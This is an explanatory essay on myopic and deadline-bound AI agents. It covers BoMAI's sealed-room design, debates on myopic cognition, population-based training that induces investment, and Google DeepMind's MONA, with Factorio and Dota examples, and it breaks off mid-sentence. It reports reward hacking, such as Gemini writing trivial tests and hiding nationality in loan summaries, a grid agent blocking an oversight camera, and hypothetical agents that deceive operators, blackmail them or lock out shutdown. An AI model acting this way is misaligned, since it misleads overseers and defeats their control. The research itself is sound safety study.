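BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize the total reward of the current episode. It doesn't discount rewards within the episode, so its planning horizon is limited by the episode's end rather than by a low discount factor. It is myopic only in that it ignores other episodes.

The argument for BoMAI's safety is that it can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves. By then the episode is over and the operator has given all the episode's rewards, so nothing BoMAI causes outside can increase them. Any power it seeks is, as Cohen and colleagues put it, "bounded in scope to within the box".

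BoMAI also has to learn, so in some episodes it lets a human mentor, who is not the operator, choose its actions. It is more likely to do this when it expects to gain more information from the episode. An agent that values only the current episode would not give up reward to learn something useful only in later ones, so the design includes this rule separately from reward maximization. BoMAI thus becomes more capable from one episode to the next without valuing capability. Cohen and colleagues prove that its expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of consulting the mentor falls to zero.

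### What the theorem covers

The safety argument is about the real room, but BoMAI acts on its beliefs about the room, which are wrong at first. A problem would remain even if BoMAI predicted perfectly, because the computer stores the rewards in its memory. BoMAI might believe that its reward is what the operator gives, or that it is the number that ends up in memory. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so BoMAI can't distinguish them from experience. Under the second, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that alters the memory.

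Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI favor the first kind of hypothesis from the start. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts observations and rewards, with limited working memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. A program that treats the outside world as frozen during the episode can wait until the episode ends to update its model of that world. A program in which outside events affect the current rewards has to track those events during the episode, which presumably takes more memory.

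BoMAI's initial confidence in a program is multiplied by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each extra unit of memory the program uses during an episode. Suppose two programs predict equally well and differ only in that the second uses ten more units. At β = 0.5, BoMAI initially gives the first about a thousand times the probability of the second. At β = 0.1, the ratio is ten billion. The ratio never changes, because both programs fit the evidence equally well. BoMAI plans with the single most probable program, so it never acts on the second.

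A program is *benign* if its rewards for an episode don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode cause. By the theorem, the probability that BoMAI plans only with benign programs from some episode onward approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

The proof needs two main assumptions. The first is that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. This makes the design impossible to run in practice, since BoMAI would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. The second, the Space Requirements Assumption, is that any sufficiently accurate program that isn't benign uses more memory than a perfectly accurate one. Under these assumptions, BoMAI's chosen program eventually becomes accurate, and a severe enough penalty makes it very likely that the program uses no more memory than the true one, in which case it must be benign.

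The second assumption has little evidence behind it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter compare ten standard test environments for reinforcement learning in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), an extended version of the paper. For each environment, they take the smallest neural network with an above-median score. Its widest layer has 20 units in an environment described by two variables, and 400 and 1,600 units in two environments with 24 variables each. They call this evidence preliminary. The last two environments are equally large by their measure, so size can't explain the difference in width between them, and the second is a harder version of the first. The comparison also doesn't test what happens when an outside world is added to a model of a room. According to the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a new prior made two of the argument's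 earlier assumptions obsolete, and the conclusion now depends on the one discussed here.

### Why the result holds only in the long run

"Asymptotically" in the title means that the guarantee applies after enough episodes. The theorem doesn't specify how many, and until then BoMAI might plan with a program in which outside power is useful. For any fixed β, there may also be some chance that the safe period never begins.

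Lowering β reduces this chance, but it can also slow learning. If the true program needs a lot of memory, a severe penalty gives it a very low initial probability. Cohen and colleagues prove an upper limit on BoMAI's total exploration that is inversely proportional to this probability, so BoMAI may need the mentor for longer.

The BoMAI paper offers only an informal argument for the early period, which it acknowledges is hand-waving. BoMAI should soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. It should learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. The argument is plausible for crude escape plans, but the demonstrations don't refute the hypothesis about altered memory, because nobody alters the memory during them.

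### Power that arrives too late

The reasoning behind BoMAI applies to any agent with a deadline. Such an agent values power or technology only for the rewards it brings between the time it becomes usable and the deadline. Power or technology that becomes usable only after the deadline brings no reward, so the agent loses any reward it gave up to get it.

With a deadline of H steps, the mining robot builds the drill only if m(H−τ) > H, where τ is the building time and m is the multiple by which the drill raises output. If τ is at least H, the left side is zero or negative, so the robot won't build however large m is. Discounting doesn't have this effect unless γ is exactly 0. Even at γ = 0.5, a robot without a deadline would spend fifty steps building a drill that multiplied its output by more than about 10^15.

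The agent must also be confident that the deadline is real. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, and the agent assigns a 0.2% chance that seizing control would let it go on collecting full reward for a million steps after the episode. The expected reward from that chance is 2,000, twice the most the agent could collect within the episode. BoMAI ignores unlikely possibilities like this because it plans with only the most probable program, but an agent that averages over its hypotheses would take them into account.

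An agent that gains nothing from power outside the episode also has no reason to avoid causing harm there. If an answer earns a high reward now and does damage next year, the damage doesn't lower the agent's reward.

### What is still worthwhile before the deadline

An investment is still worthwhile if it increases total reward within the episode, as the drill did for the mining robot. Suppose BoMAI has 100 steps and can earn 0.5 per step by answering questions immediately. If it instead spends the first 20 steps learning what the operator finds convincing, earning nothing, and then earns 0.8 per step for the remaining 80, its total rises from 50 to 64.

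Capture is also still possible, and the main thing to capture inside the room is the operator's judgment. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which need to be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell whether they are. It also has an incentive to keep the door closed. For example, if the operator describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment, a truthful "yes" would end the episode, and BoMAI would lose all its remaining reward.

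They don't consider deception in the room an existential danger, because people can discover a faulty answer and try again. For example, the operators could ask in the next episode for the best argument against a proposal. They take blackmail more seriously, since BoMAI could threaten to cause harm outside unless it gets a high reward. They answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can make the threat empty by doing nothing after leaving. This works if the operator recognizes every way in which BoMAI might be using him, which is harder if BoMAI is much more intelligent than he is.

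An agent that isn't confined to a sealed room can quickly seize control of more of its surroundings. Suppose a robot has 30 minutes to fold laundry and can spend the first three locking the door so that nobody can switch it off. If it leaves the door unlocked, it has a probability p of being switched off at the start, so it can expect 30(1−p) minutes of folding. Locking the door leaves it 27 minutes, which is better if p is above 10%. A plan to take over the world that needs a day would be no use to this robot, because it is rewarded only for what happens in those 30 minutes.

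Which projects a deadline rules out depends on how fast the agent can work. If a tool triples output, an agent with an eight-hour shift should build it only if that takes less than 5 hours and 20 minutes. A tool that takes 40 hours to build is therefore not worth building, but it becomes worth building once the agent can build it more than 7.5 times as fast, even though the agent's goal and deadline haven't changed. This is true whether the agent has become faster at everything or only at building. A time limit short enough to exclude dangerous projects may therefore become too long as technology improves.

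A short-sighted agent can also do long-term work for someone else. Cohen and colleagues suggest that operators could reward BoMAI for proposing a promising research agenda. BoMAI would then help plan technology that matures decades later, because the operator rewards the plan today. Outside a sealed room, a rival with a long planning horizon could reward a short-sighted agent for seizing something on its behalf.

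### Would training produce a myopic agent?

BoMAI is myopic by definition, because the formula for its behavior adds up only the rewards of one episode. Developers usually train a neural network instead, and they can't specify its goals directly. Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, therefore distinguish myopic training, in which the rewards cover only a short period, from myopic cognition, in which the system's own goals cover only a short period. Myopic training may produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it.

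Some alignment researchers hope that myopic cognition could avoid convergent instrumental goals altogether. An agent with an extremely high time preference never gives up reward now for more later, so it should have no drive to gather resources or resist being switched off. These researchers think such an agent could still be highly intelligent, since an intelligent agent could in principle have almost any goal, including preferring one paperclip now to a hundred in a minute.

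Critics accept that such an agent is possible but consider it very unnatural. Even an agent with short-term goals has to understand lasting things. If it handles a rock, it will model the rock as a solid object that keeps its shape, and that model works just as well for planning years ahead. They argue that nobody knows how to separate thinking about the long term from caring about it. If developers search for programs that think well about the long term, the first ones they find will probably also care about it.

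The critics also argue that if myopia rules out convergent instrumental goals, building a myopic agent is at least as hard as building an agent without those goals, because anyone who does the first has also done the second. This argument is valid, but it doesn't show that either task is hard. If myopia turned out to be easy to train, agents without convergent instrumental goals would be easy to obtain too. The dispute therefore depends on the empirical claim about what a search finds first.

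Both sides also need to specify how short the horizon is. Optimal agents with independent random rewards have no convergent goals at γ = 0, as the small decision graphs showed, but an agent that cares about a whole episode can still want tools, information and protection from interruption. A very short horizon makes the agent less useful, and critics ask what important task it could do. A horizon long enough for the most valuable tasks may also be long enough for seizing power.

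Hubinger (2021), in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, strongly doubts that finding a proper notion of myopia is a fundamental obstacle. His proof of concept is LCDT, a decision procedure in which an agent assumes that its choices can't influence other agents. He concedes that LCDT is less natural than he would like, because designers have to build in a concept of what counts as an agent. He expects that a more natural version exists. The concession gives the critics some support, since they don't deny that a myopic design is possible.

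It is hard to tell from training alone whether a system is myopic. If nothing done in one episode affects the next, a system that cares only about the current episode and one that cares about all of them behave identically. Researchers can expose the difference by letting one episode affect another.

### Acting for other episodes without patience

Xu and Hubinger imagine a button that gives the agent a reward of +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An ordinary agent with a discount factor of γ per episode should press it if γ is below 0.1. An agent that cares only about the current episode should therefore always press it, but Xu and Hubinger describe two ways it might refrain.

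The first depends on how similar the agents in different episodes are. Suppose they all reason in nearly the same way and know it. An agent that decides to refrain then has evidence that its predecessor also refrained, which spared it the loss of 10. If both press, it gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if both refrain, it gets 0. By this reasoning, an agent that is unsure of the similarity should still refrain if its estimate of the chance that its predecessor pressed would be more than ten percentage points higher if it pressed than if it refrained.

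The threshold is again 0.1, but it now applies to similarity between agents rather than patience. The same reasoning could lead the agent to build equipment that only its successors will use, because it expects its predecessors to have done the same for it. An agent that considers only what its action causes would reject this reasoning, because its predecessor has already either pressed or not, and pressing now gains 1 in both cases.

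The second way is uncertainty about the time. In this version, pressing reduces the reward of every agent after step 1,000 by 10. An agent that doesn't know which step it is in may be one of those agents, and it should refrain from pressing if it thinks this is more than 10% likely. If it knows the total number of steps and thinks it is equally likely to be in any of them, it refrains when there are more than 1,111. It behaves as if it cared about the future, although it is protecting only itself. Xu and Hubinger worry that a system unsure whether it is still in training might behave deceptively for a similar reason.

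BoMAI seems less exposed to both. It plans with a complete record of earlier episodes, so it already knows what it did in the previous one, and its present choice gives it no further evidence about that. Xu and Hubinger suggest that planning with the single most probable hypothesis might also help. In the second button example, if the agent is choosing between "early" and "late", the threshold for refraining then rises from 10% to 50%. But a reply to their post points out that this doesn't help if the agent's most probable hypothesis is itself strange, such as that it is in a simulation.

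Xu and Hubinger consider a deliberately limited "dumb decision theory", under which an agent would never cooperate with copies of itself merely because they are similar, and would never be unsure which step it is in. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, partly fits this description. Xu and Hubinger object that agents using causal decision theory would change themselves into agents that do cooperate, because such agents do better in many situations. This objection is weaker for an agent that cares only about the current episode, because it gains from the change only if the benefit comes before the episode ends.

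Even a reliably myopic agent might not press the button, because its goal for the current episode could be to leave it alone. Xu and Hubinger point out that any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, including a sequence that builds up power over many episodes. They think training is unlikely to produce the most troublesome goals of this kind, such as doing well in training itself, because these seem more complicated than the goals developers usually train for.

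## Learners trained to ignore the future

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran a test similar to Xu and Hubinger's button thought experiment, but on real learning algorithms. They set the discount factor to 0, so that each learner should ignore everything after the current step, but some learners still made a small investment when given the chance.

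### An investment that pays at the next step

The test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous action, so its reward depends on both its current action and the one before.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the previous step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the previous step | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1/2 now, whichever row it is in, and raises it by 1 at the next step, whichever column it then chooses. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if γ is above 1/2. An agent gets 0 per step if it always cooperates and −1/2 if it always defects.

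At γ = 0 the later return has no weight, so the learner should always defect. It can't observe its previous action, but defecting brings 1/2 more in both rows, so it doesn't need to. Krueger and colleagues count defection as passing because they are testing whether a learner that is meant to be myopic really is.

The basic learner uses REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they earned more reward. Its policy is a single adjustable number that sets the probability of defecting. At γ = 0, the algorithm credits each action only with that step's reward. The agent can't change its previous action by then, so on average every update makes cooperation less likely. As expected, these learners almost never settled on cooperating.

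### How selection can favor investment

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After every interval of T steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trained at γ = 0, and its performance was measured by its reward at the last step of the interval. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated more than they defected.

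A short calculation shows why. Suppose a learner cooperates with probability q at every step. Its average reward is

q − q/2 − 1/2 = −(1−q)/2,

which is −1/2 if it always defects, −1/4 if it chooses by coin toss and 0 if it always cooperates. Learners that cooperate more therefore tend to perform better, and copying the best performers spreads cooperation, even though each learner's own updates push the other way. A learner that switches from cooperating to defecting gains 1/2 for one step, but from then on it gets −1/2 per step and falls behind.

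Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms. Selection may favor learners for their results over more than one step, or it may respond to a correlation between a learner's current and past actions. To test these mechanisms separately, they built two more learners, each with only one of them.

For the longer period, a second REINFORCE process replaced the copying and adjusted the learners to maximize total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was above 1. This makes sense because the total must cover at least two steps to include both the reward a learner gives up by cooperating and the reward it gets in return.

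For the correlation, they used Q-learning at γ = 0 with no selection. This algorithm averages the rewards that followed each action and chooses the action with the higher average, except in a tenth of steps, when it chooses at random. If both previous actions were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But an agent that tends to repeat itself mostly cooperates after cooperating, which brings 0, and defects after defecting, which brings −1/2. Its average for cooperating can then be at least as high as its average for defecting. The effect resembles the reasoning of Xu and Hubinger's agents, who treat their own choice as evidence of what their predecessors did, but here it comes only from averaging past rewards.

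In three of the first five runs, the Q-learning agent went on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. In the runs that failed the test, the average rewards for cooperating and defecting both stayed near −0.07. Given these averages, the reward table implies that about 7% of cooperative actions followed a defection and about 43% of defections followed cooperation. Since an agent switches to defecting about as often as it switches back, it must cooperate roughly 86% of the time, which is consistent with the observed range.

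In a larger set of 30 runs, which included the first five, 10 failed. Cooperation also persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. However, it depended on starting the agent with one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and with its previous action set to "cooperate". Without these starting conditions, Q-learning always learned to defect. The Q-learning result shows that correlation alone can produce investment at γ = 0, but not that it often does. The result with population-based training is more worrying for anyone who relies on myopia, because it didn't need these conditions and developers use this kind of selection to tune real systems.

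### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive with a method they call context swapping. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners, and each learner moves to the next copy after every step. A learner that cooperates loses 1/2, but the return of 1 goes to the learner that arrives after it, as if a robot built a drill in a mine it had to leave before the drill was ready. To work fully, the method needs more copies than there are steps in an interval, so that no learner returns to a copy before the next round of selection.

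Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the basic learners. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in every run.

It didn't work in a simulated news service, where a small neural network predicted which type of article a user would click and its prediction determined the top article. Seeing an article made users more interested in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. A recommender could therefore become more accurate by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, those trained this way caused more change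 than others of equal accuracy. Below 60%, they caused less, which suggests that a learner needs some skill before it can exploit the incentive.

Context swapping did not significantly affect these changes. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the simulated audiences become less alike over time, so each swap gives a recommender users who need different predictions. The same problem would affect most real uses, since developers rarely have many identical copies of a market or a group of people.

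### Foresight from an overseer

Context swapping also prevents a learner from benefiting from investments that its developers want. Google DeepMind's training method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is designed to keep those investments and exclude the rest. At each step the agent receives the usual immediate reward plus an approval reward, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training maximizes this sum for one step only, which is equivalent to γ = 0.

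In the prisoner's dilemma above, a learner with γ = 0 would cooperate if an overseer added more than 1/2 to its reward for cooperating. A learner trained this way can therefore build tools or gather information that pays off much later, provided that the overseer recognizes the value of doing so in advance. This is another way a short-sighted agent can have a drive to build capability, though here it depends on the overseer's foresight.

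MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in an unwanted way through several steps that only work together. Such a plan is also an investment, because an early step sets up a later gain. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the early step with that gain, but MONA doesn't. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its current state and current rewards. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its present action.

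"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same rewards, but only ordinary training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent received less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests that neither agent saw.

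In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, the applicant's finances predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored more because it learned to describe the same finances more negatively for applicants of one nationality. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's hardly changed.

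The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, for a reward of 1 each. Each step reduces the reward by only 0.01, so blocking the camera increases the total reward even if it takes dozens of extra steps. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't. Training with MONA even removed the behavior from an agent that already blocked the camera every time.

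Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized in Camera Dropbox. When the approval signal was poor, a one-step agent often failed at the task and needed a longer horizon. If the horizon was too long, the agent blocked the camera, though longer horizons remained safe when blocking required more boxes. The horizon must be long enough for the task but too short for the hack, which is possible only if the hack takes longer than the task, as with the deadlines in the sealed room.

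### What MONA gives up

MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't optimize total reward. How much useful performance it loses depends on the overseer. If the overseer's approval equals the true future value of each action under the best policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the future value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. But MONA can't easily learn a good strategy that no overseer would recognize. Farquhar and colleagues' example is the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players and turned out to be brilliant. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones.

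It also doesn't stop hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, for instance, an agent could write code that returns the expected answer to each test.

The approval also must not depend on what happens after the action, because approval based on results brings back the incentive that one-step training had removed. In one version of the loan experiment, an unchanging copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and its result served as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, because the copy responded to the tone.

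Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, rechecked the published data and tried a more realistic kind of approval. In the original results, the ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never blocked it and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures come from the original team's released data, so they confirm its report but aren't an independent replication of the training.

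Heath then replaced the perfect approval with simple models trained to predict whether an action would lead to intended behavior or to hacking. The best agent never blocked the camera but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. The experiment therefore leaves open whether MONA stays both safe and useful with an imperfect overseer.

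### Discounting in the training of language models

Developers of language models, by contrast, usually don't discount at all. In the standard setup, each step produces one token (a word or part of a word), an episode is one complete response, and the only reward comes at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) both describe a discount factor of γ = 1 as common, and the former notes that this is possible because every episode has a finite length. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses the same undiscounted model. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, gives all tokens equal weight unless someone adds a discount, as *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) does.

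Long responses are a practical reason not to discount. At γ = 0.999 per token, a reward 10,000 tokens away has a weight of about 0.00005, so the opening of a long solution would get almost no credit for the correct answer. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), a paper on an open project to train reasoning models, reports that setting γ to 1 had a significant effect on large-scale training.

The break-even rule for the drill implies that a lower γ would discourage longer reasoning. Reasoning for longer is a capability investment within the episode, because it delays the reward but makes it more likely. Suppose 1,000 more tokens of reasoning raise the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 75%. This multiplies the expected reward by 1.5, so it is worthwhile only if γ is above 1.5^(−1/1000), or about 0.9996. At γ = 1, any improvement is worthwhile if the extra reasoning fits within the length limit.

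An experiment in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) is consistent with this. Lowering the discount factor for correct answers made the model switch between approaches more often, quickly giving up on those that didn't seem to lead immediately to a correct answer.

Some developers use this effect deliberately to save time. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training that discounts the reward for a correct answer for each reasoning token, but not for the tokens in the final answer. The method draws on the idea of a Blackwell-optimal policy. If γ is close enough to 1, the best policy keeps its reasoning as short as it can without losing accuracy.

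Discounting is more common for agents that search the web or use other tools over many turns, but practice varies. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), which the company released to users, averages 23 reasoning steps per task. In its training, step i of a successful attempt with T steps received the final reward multiplied by γ^(T−i), with γ below 1. If γ were 0.95, the first step of a 23-step success would receive 32% of the reward, and the first step of a 10-step success 63%. This favors shorter searches. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) also discounts from turn to turn and calls the choice of γ crucial. *EPO* (2025) does not discount (γ = 1) when training agents on multi-turn tasks in simulated environments.

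Companies don't always publish such settings, and Farquhar and colleagues call some details of their training procedure proprietary. In the published examples, training usually gives full or nearly full weight to a reward at the end of the episode and none to anything afterwards. This is a deadline rather than a low discount factor, so by the earlier arithmetic it favors any investment that yields a net gain before the response or task ends. As developers train agents on longer tasks, the deadline comes later and more investments become worthwhile.

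### From a training setting to a preference

The discount factor γ is a setting of the training algorithm that determines how much credit an earlier action gets for a later reward. The finished model's behavior comes from the resulting updates and from what the model learned before, and the model need not weigh future outcomes by γ or by any other fixed number. A model is therefore not necessarily patient because it was trained at γ = 1, or myopic because it was trained at γ = 0.

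Some learners in the experiments above were more far-sighted than their γ implied, and others were less. Krueger and colleagues' learners trained at γ = 0 and still invested, because selection outside the basic algorithm favored it. Heath notes that the MONA agents in the neural-network version of Camera Dropbox trained with γ = 1. They were still short-sighted because the program split their experience into single-step episodes, so there was no later reward for γ to multiply.

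Training may also use several discount factors at once. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* describes an experiment with a low discount factor for a repetition penalty and a higher one for the correct-answer reward. The low factor helped direct the penalty at the tokens that repeated earlier text. Neither factor measures how much weight the model gives to future outcomes, and there is no obvious way to combine them into a number that does.

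A large change in γ can have little effect on what an agent learns. *Back to the Definition* (2026) compares values from 0.8 to 0.99 for agents in two simulated environments, ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebShop (online shopping). Raising γ across that range extends the planning horizon, measured as 1/(1−γ), from 5 steps to 100, but the score rose only from 95.6 to 96.9 in ALFWorld and from 76.3 to 81.0 in WebShop. If the only reward is for finishing the task, finishing is better than failing at every γ above 0, so agents with very different values of γ can learn nearly the same behavior. The paper attributes the gain to credit reaching the early steps more easily, which suggests that the agents learned better rather than became more patient.

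Language models also start reinforcement learning with habits from earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues point out that models trained only to predict the next token can still write coherent paragraphs. They add that if developers give a model a stable character, it may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never directly encouraged. In one run of their loan experiment, they accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality. The model still hid nationality in the summary's tone, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality. If a model's earlier habits can outweigh a reward it receives directly, they could also outweigh the effect of a discount factor.

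The discount factor γ is an even weaker guide to whether a model pursues outcomes after the episode, because myopic and far-sighted models can behave identically in training. Even setting γ to 0 or 1 doesn't settle this.

Researchers can instead estimate a discount factor from behavior. In the prisoner's dilemma above, they could keep the later reward from cooperating at 1 and vary c, the immediate reward the agent gives up to cooperate. An agent that compares the two should cooperate whenever its discount factor, γ, is above c. If it cooperates when c is 0.5 but not when c is 0.8, it behaves as if γ were between those values, whatever number its developers used in training. This wouldn't show that the agent values the future, however. The learners that cooperated after population-based training would appear patient in such a test, but their entire policy was one number, the probability of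 defecting.

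## Software agents in factory, strategy and business games

An agent that passes up a worthwhile investment can look impatient for three reasons. It may discount later rewards heavily, not look far enough ahead to see that the investment would bring them, or be unable to carry out a plan that takes hundreds of steps. People call all three a short "horizon". Games can help researchers tell them apart, because players must repeatedly choose between producing now and improving their means of production, and researchers can record every choice.

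### Research and production in Factorio

In the video game Factorio, a player starts with raw materials such as iron ore and coal, builds machines to process them, and can eventually launch a rocket. Research unlocks better machines. In *Factorio Learning Environment*, Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025) had six language models play the game by writing short Python programs. In the open-play task, the only instruction was to build the largest possible factory. Each model had eight runs of 5,000 steps and wrote one program per step. It could see its last 32 steps in full and a short summary of earlier ones.

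The production score after t steps is

Σ V(i) × (P(i) − C(i)),

where V(i) is the value of item i, P(i) is the amount the factory has produced so far and C(i) is the amount it has used up. Iron ore is worth 3.1 points and coal 3.0. A finished product is worth more than its ingredients, partly because the formula adds a term for the energy that goes into making it. In one example, the raw materials for a batch of plastic bars are worth 224 points and the bars 352.

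Crafting simple items by hand usually raises the score at once, while research holds it back. Laboratories use up "science packs" that the factory has to make first. Each pack adds to the score when the factory makes it and subtracts the same amount when a laboratory uses it, so the resources in it add nothing unless the new technology later increases production.

Research also quickly becomes more expensive. Hopkins and colleagues give the approximate cost of research at tier N as 1,000 × 2^(N−1) resources. Suppose a factory produces 50 resources per step, and a new technology would raise this by half. At tier 1, the research costs 1,000 resources and pays for itself in 40 steps. At tier 5, it costs 16,000 and takes 640 steps. At tier 8, it would take 5,120 steps, longer than the whole run. Because the score isn't discounted, the deadline limits which research is worthwhile here.

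Automating the production of a basic electronic circuit takes more than ten machines working together, and one misplaced machine can stop the whole factory. More advanced machines can also be worse investments. Early in the game, stone furnaces give a better return than steel ones until the player has faster conveyor belts.

### Which models invested

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest median score, 293,206. Llama-3.3-70B scored 54,998, less than a fifth of that, although it reached almost as many milestones, meaning new kinds of item and technology (26 against 28). Llama made many of the same things but didn't scale up their production.

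Only Claude consistently put resources into research, according to the results section, though the introduction also describes GPT-4o as investing heavily in it. Claude built and powered a laboratory and had unlocked electric mining drills by about step 3,000. Other models kept to short-sighted production. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, spent about 100 steps making more than 300 wooden chests by hand.

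Hopkins and colleagues conclude that agents that invest in technology score much higher, and point out that Claude's score grew by half, from about 200,000 to 300,000, once it started using the drills. That growth alone doesn't show that the drills helped, because at its average pace up to step 3,000, Claude would have gained another 133,000 points by step 5,000 without speeding up. The drills may still have helped if production had been stalling before they arrived. Claude was also the best builder of the six, so its lead over the others could come from general skill as much as from research.

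A second set of tasks, called lab-play, helps distinguish between the explanations. The models got a specific product to build and all the technology and materials they needed, so they had no investment decisions to make. Success rates therefore mainly reflect whether a model could build the product.

| Model | Lab-play success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.1% |
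| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.2% |

All of these rates are low, so difficulty carrying out plans must explain a good part of the failure to invest. The models placed machines too close together, broke factories that were already working, and repeated mistakes. In one run, GPT-4o used the same command incorrectly for 78 steps in a row and got the same error message each time.

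DeepSeek and Gemini could build simple automated factories in lab-play but rarely tried to in open play, so inability can't fully explain why they seldom attempted factories of that size. Either they didn't see that automation would be worthwhile, or they didn't act as if its later returns mattered. The experimenters can't tell which, because they didn't tell the models what research would bring or vary how much later production counted. Gemini may have made chests without comparing them with anything else.

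### Later models in the same game

These scores are out of date. The version of the paper that Hopkins and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in late 2025 has 33 lab tasks instead of 24, but its abstract still reports that models failed at complex automation such as making electronic circuits. In April 2026, the hobbyist blog post *Claude Plays Factorio* (2026) described a run in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, built a production line for iron plates that was one conveyor belt short of working. The agent had also chosen a coal drill that would need repeated refueling by hand.

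Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished the game, launching a rocket after 13.5 hours of game time, according to Madden's *GPT-5.6 Sol can beat Factorio* (2026). The model played with enemies switched off, through a Python library that held it to a human player's limits, such as how far the character can reach. Madden had meant to stop after a middle stage of research but kept going because the model was doing so well. Earlier attempts with GPT-5.5 had failed because it didn't use conveyor belts at all.

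Late in the game, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to connect some parts of its factory and repeatedly carried supplies between them instead. Madden attributes the carrying to this failure, which would make it a problem of skill rather than a decision about time. Carrying supplies by hand can be the right choice for a player about to finish, for the same reason that the mining robot shouldn't start on a drill with ten steps left.

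This is one run by one person, and it has no production score to compare with those of 2025. It does show that a language model can now complete a long chain of investments, since a rocket takes roughly ten million raw resources by Hopkins and colleagues' estimate. But it gives little evidence of whether the model would have invested by choice, because launching a rocket requires investment in research.

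### OpenAI Five and the discount factor

None of the Factorio experiments changed how much weight the agent gave to future rewards. OpenAI had done so several years earlier with OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. In the game, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Heroes collect gold, mostly by killing computer-controlled creatures (called farming), and spend it on equipment that makes them stronger. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the final system, which beat the world champions in April 2019 and won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

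A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the system acts every 0.133 seconds, or roughly 20,000 times per game. Discount factors on this scale all look close to 1, so Berner and colleagues convert them into game time with

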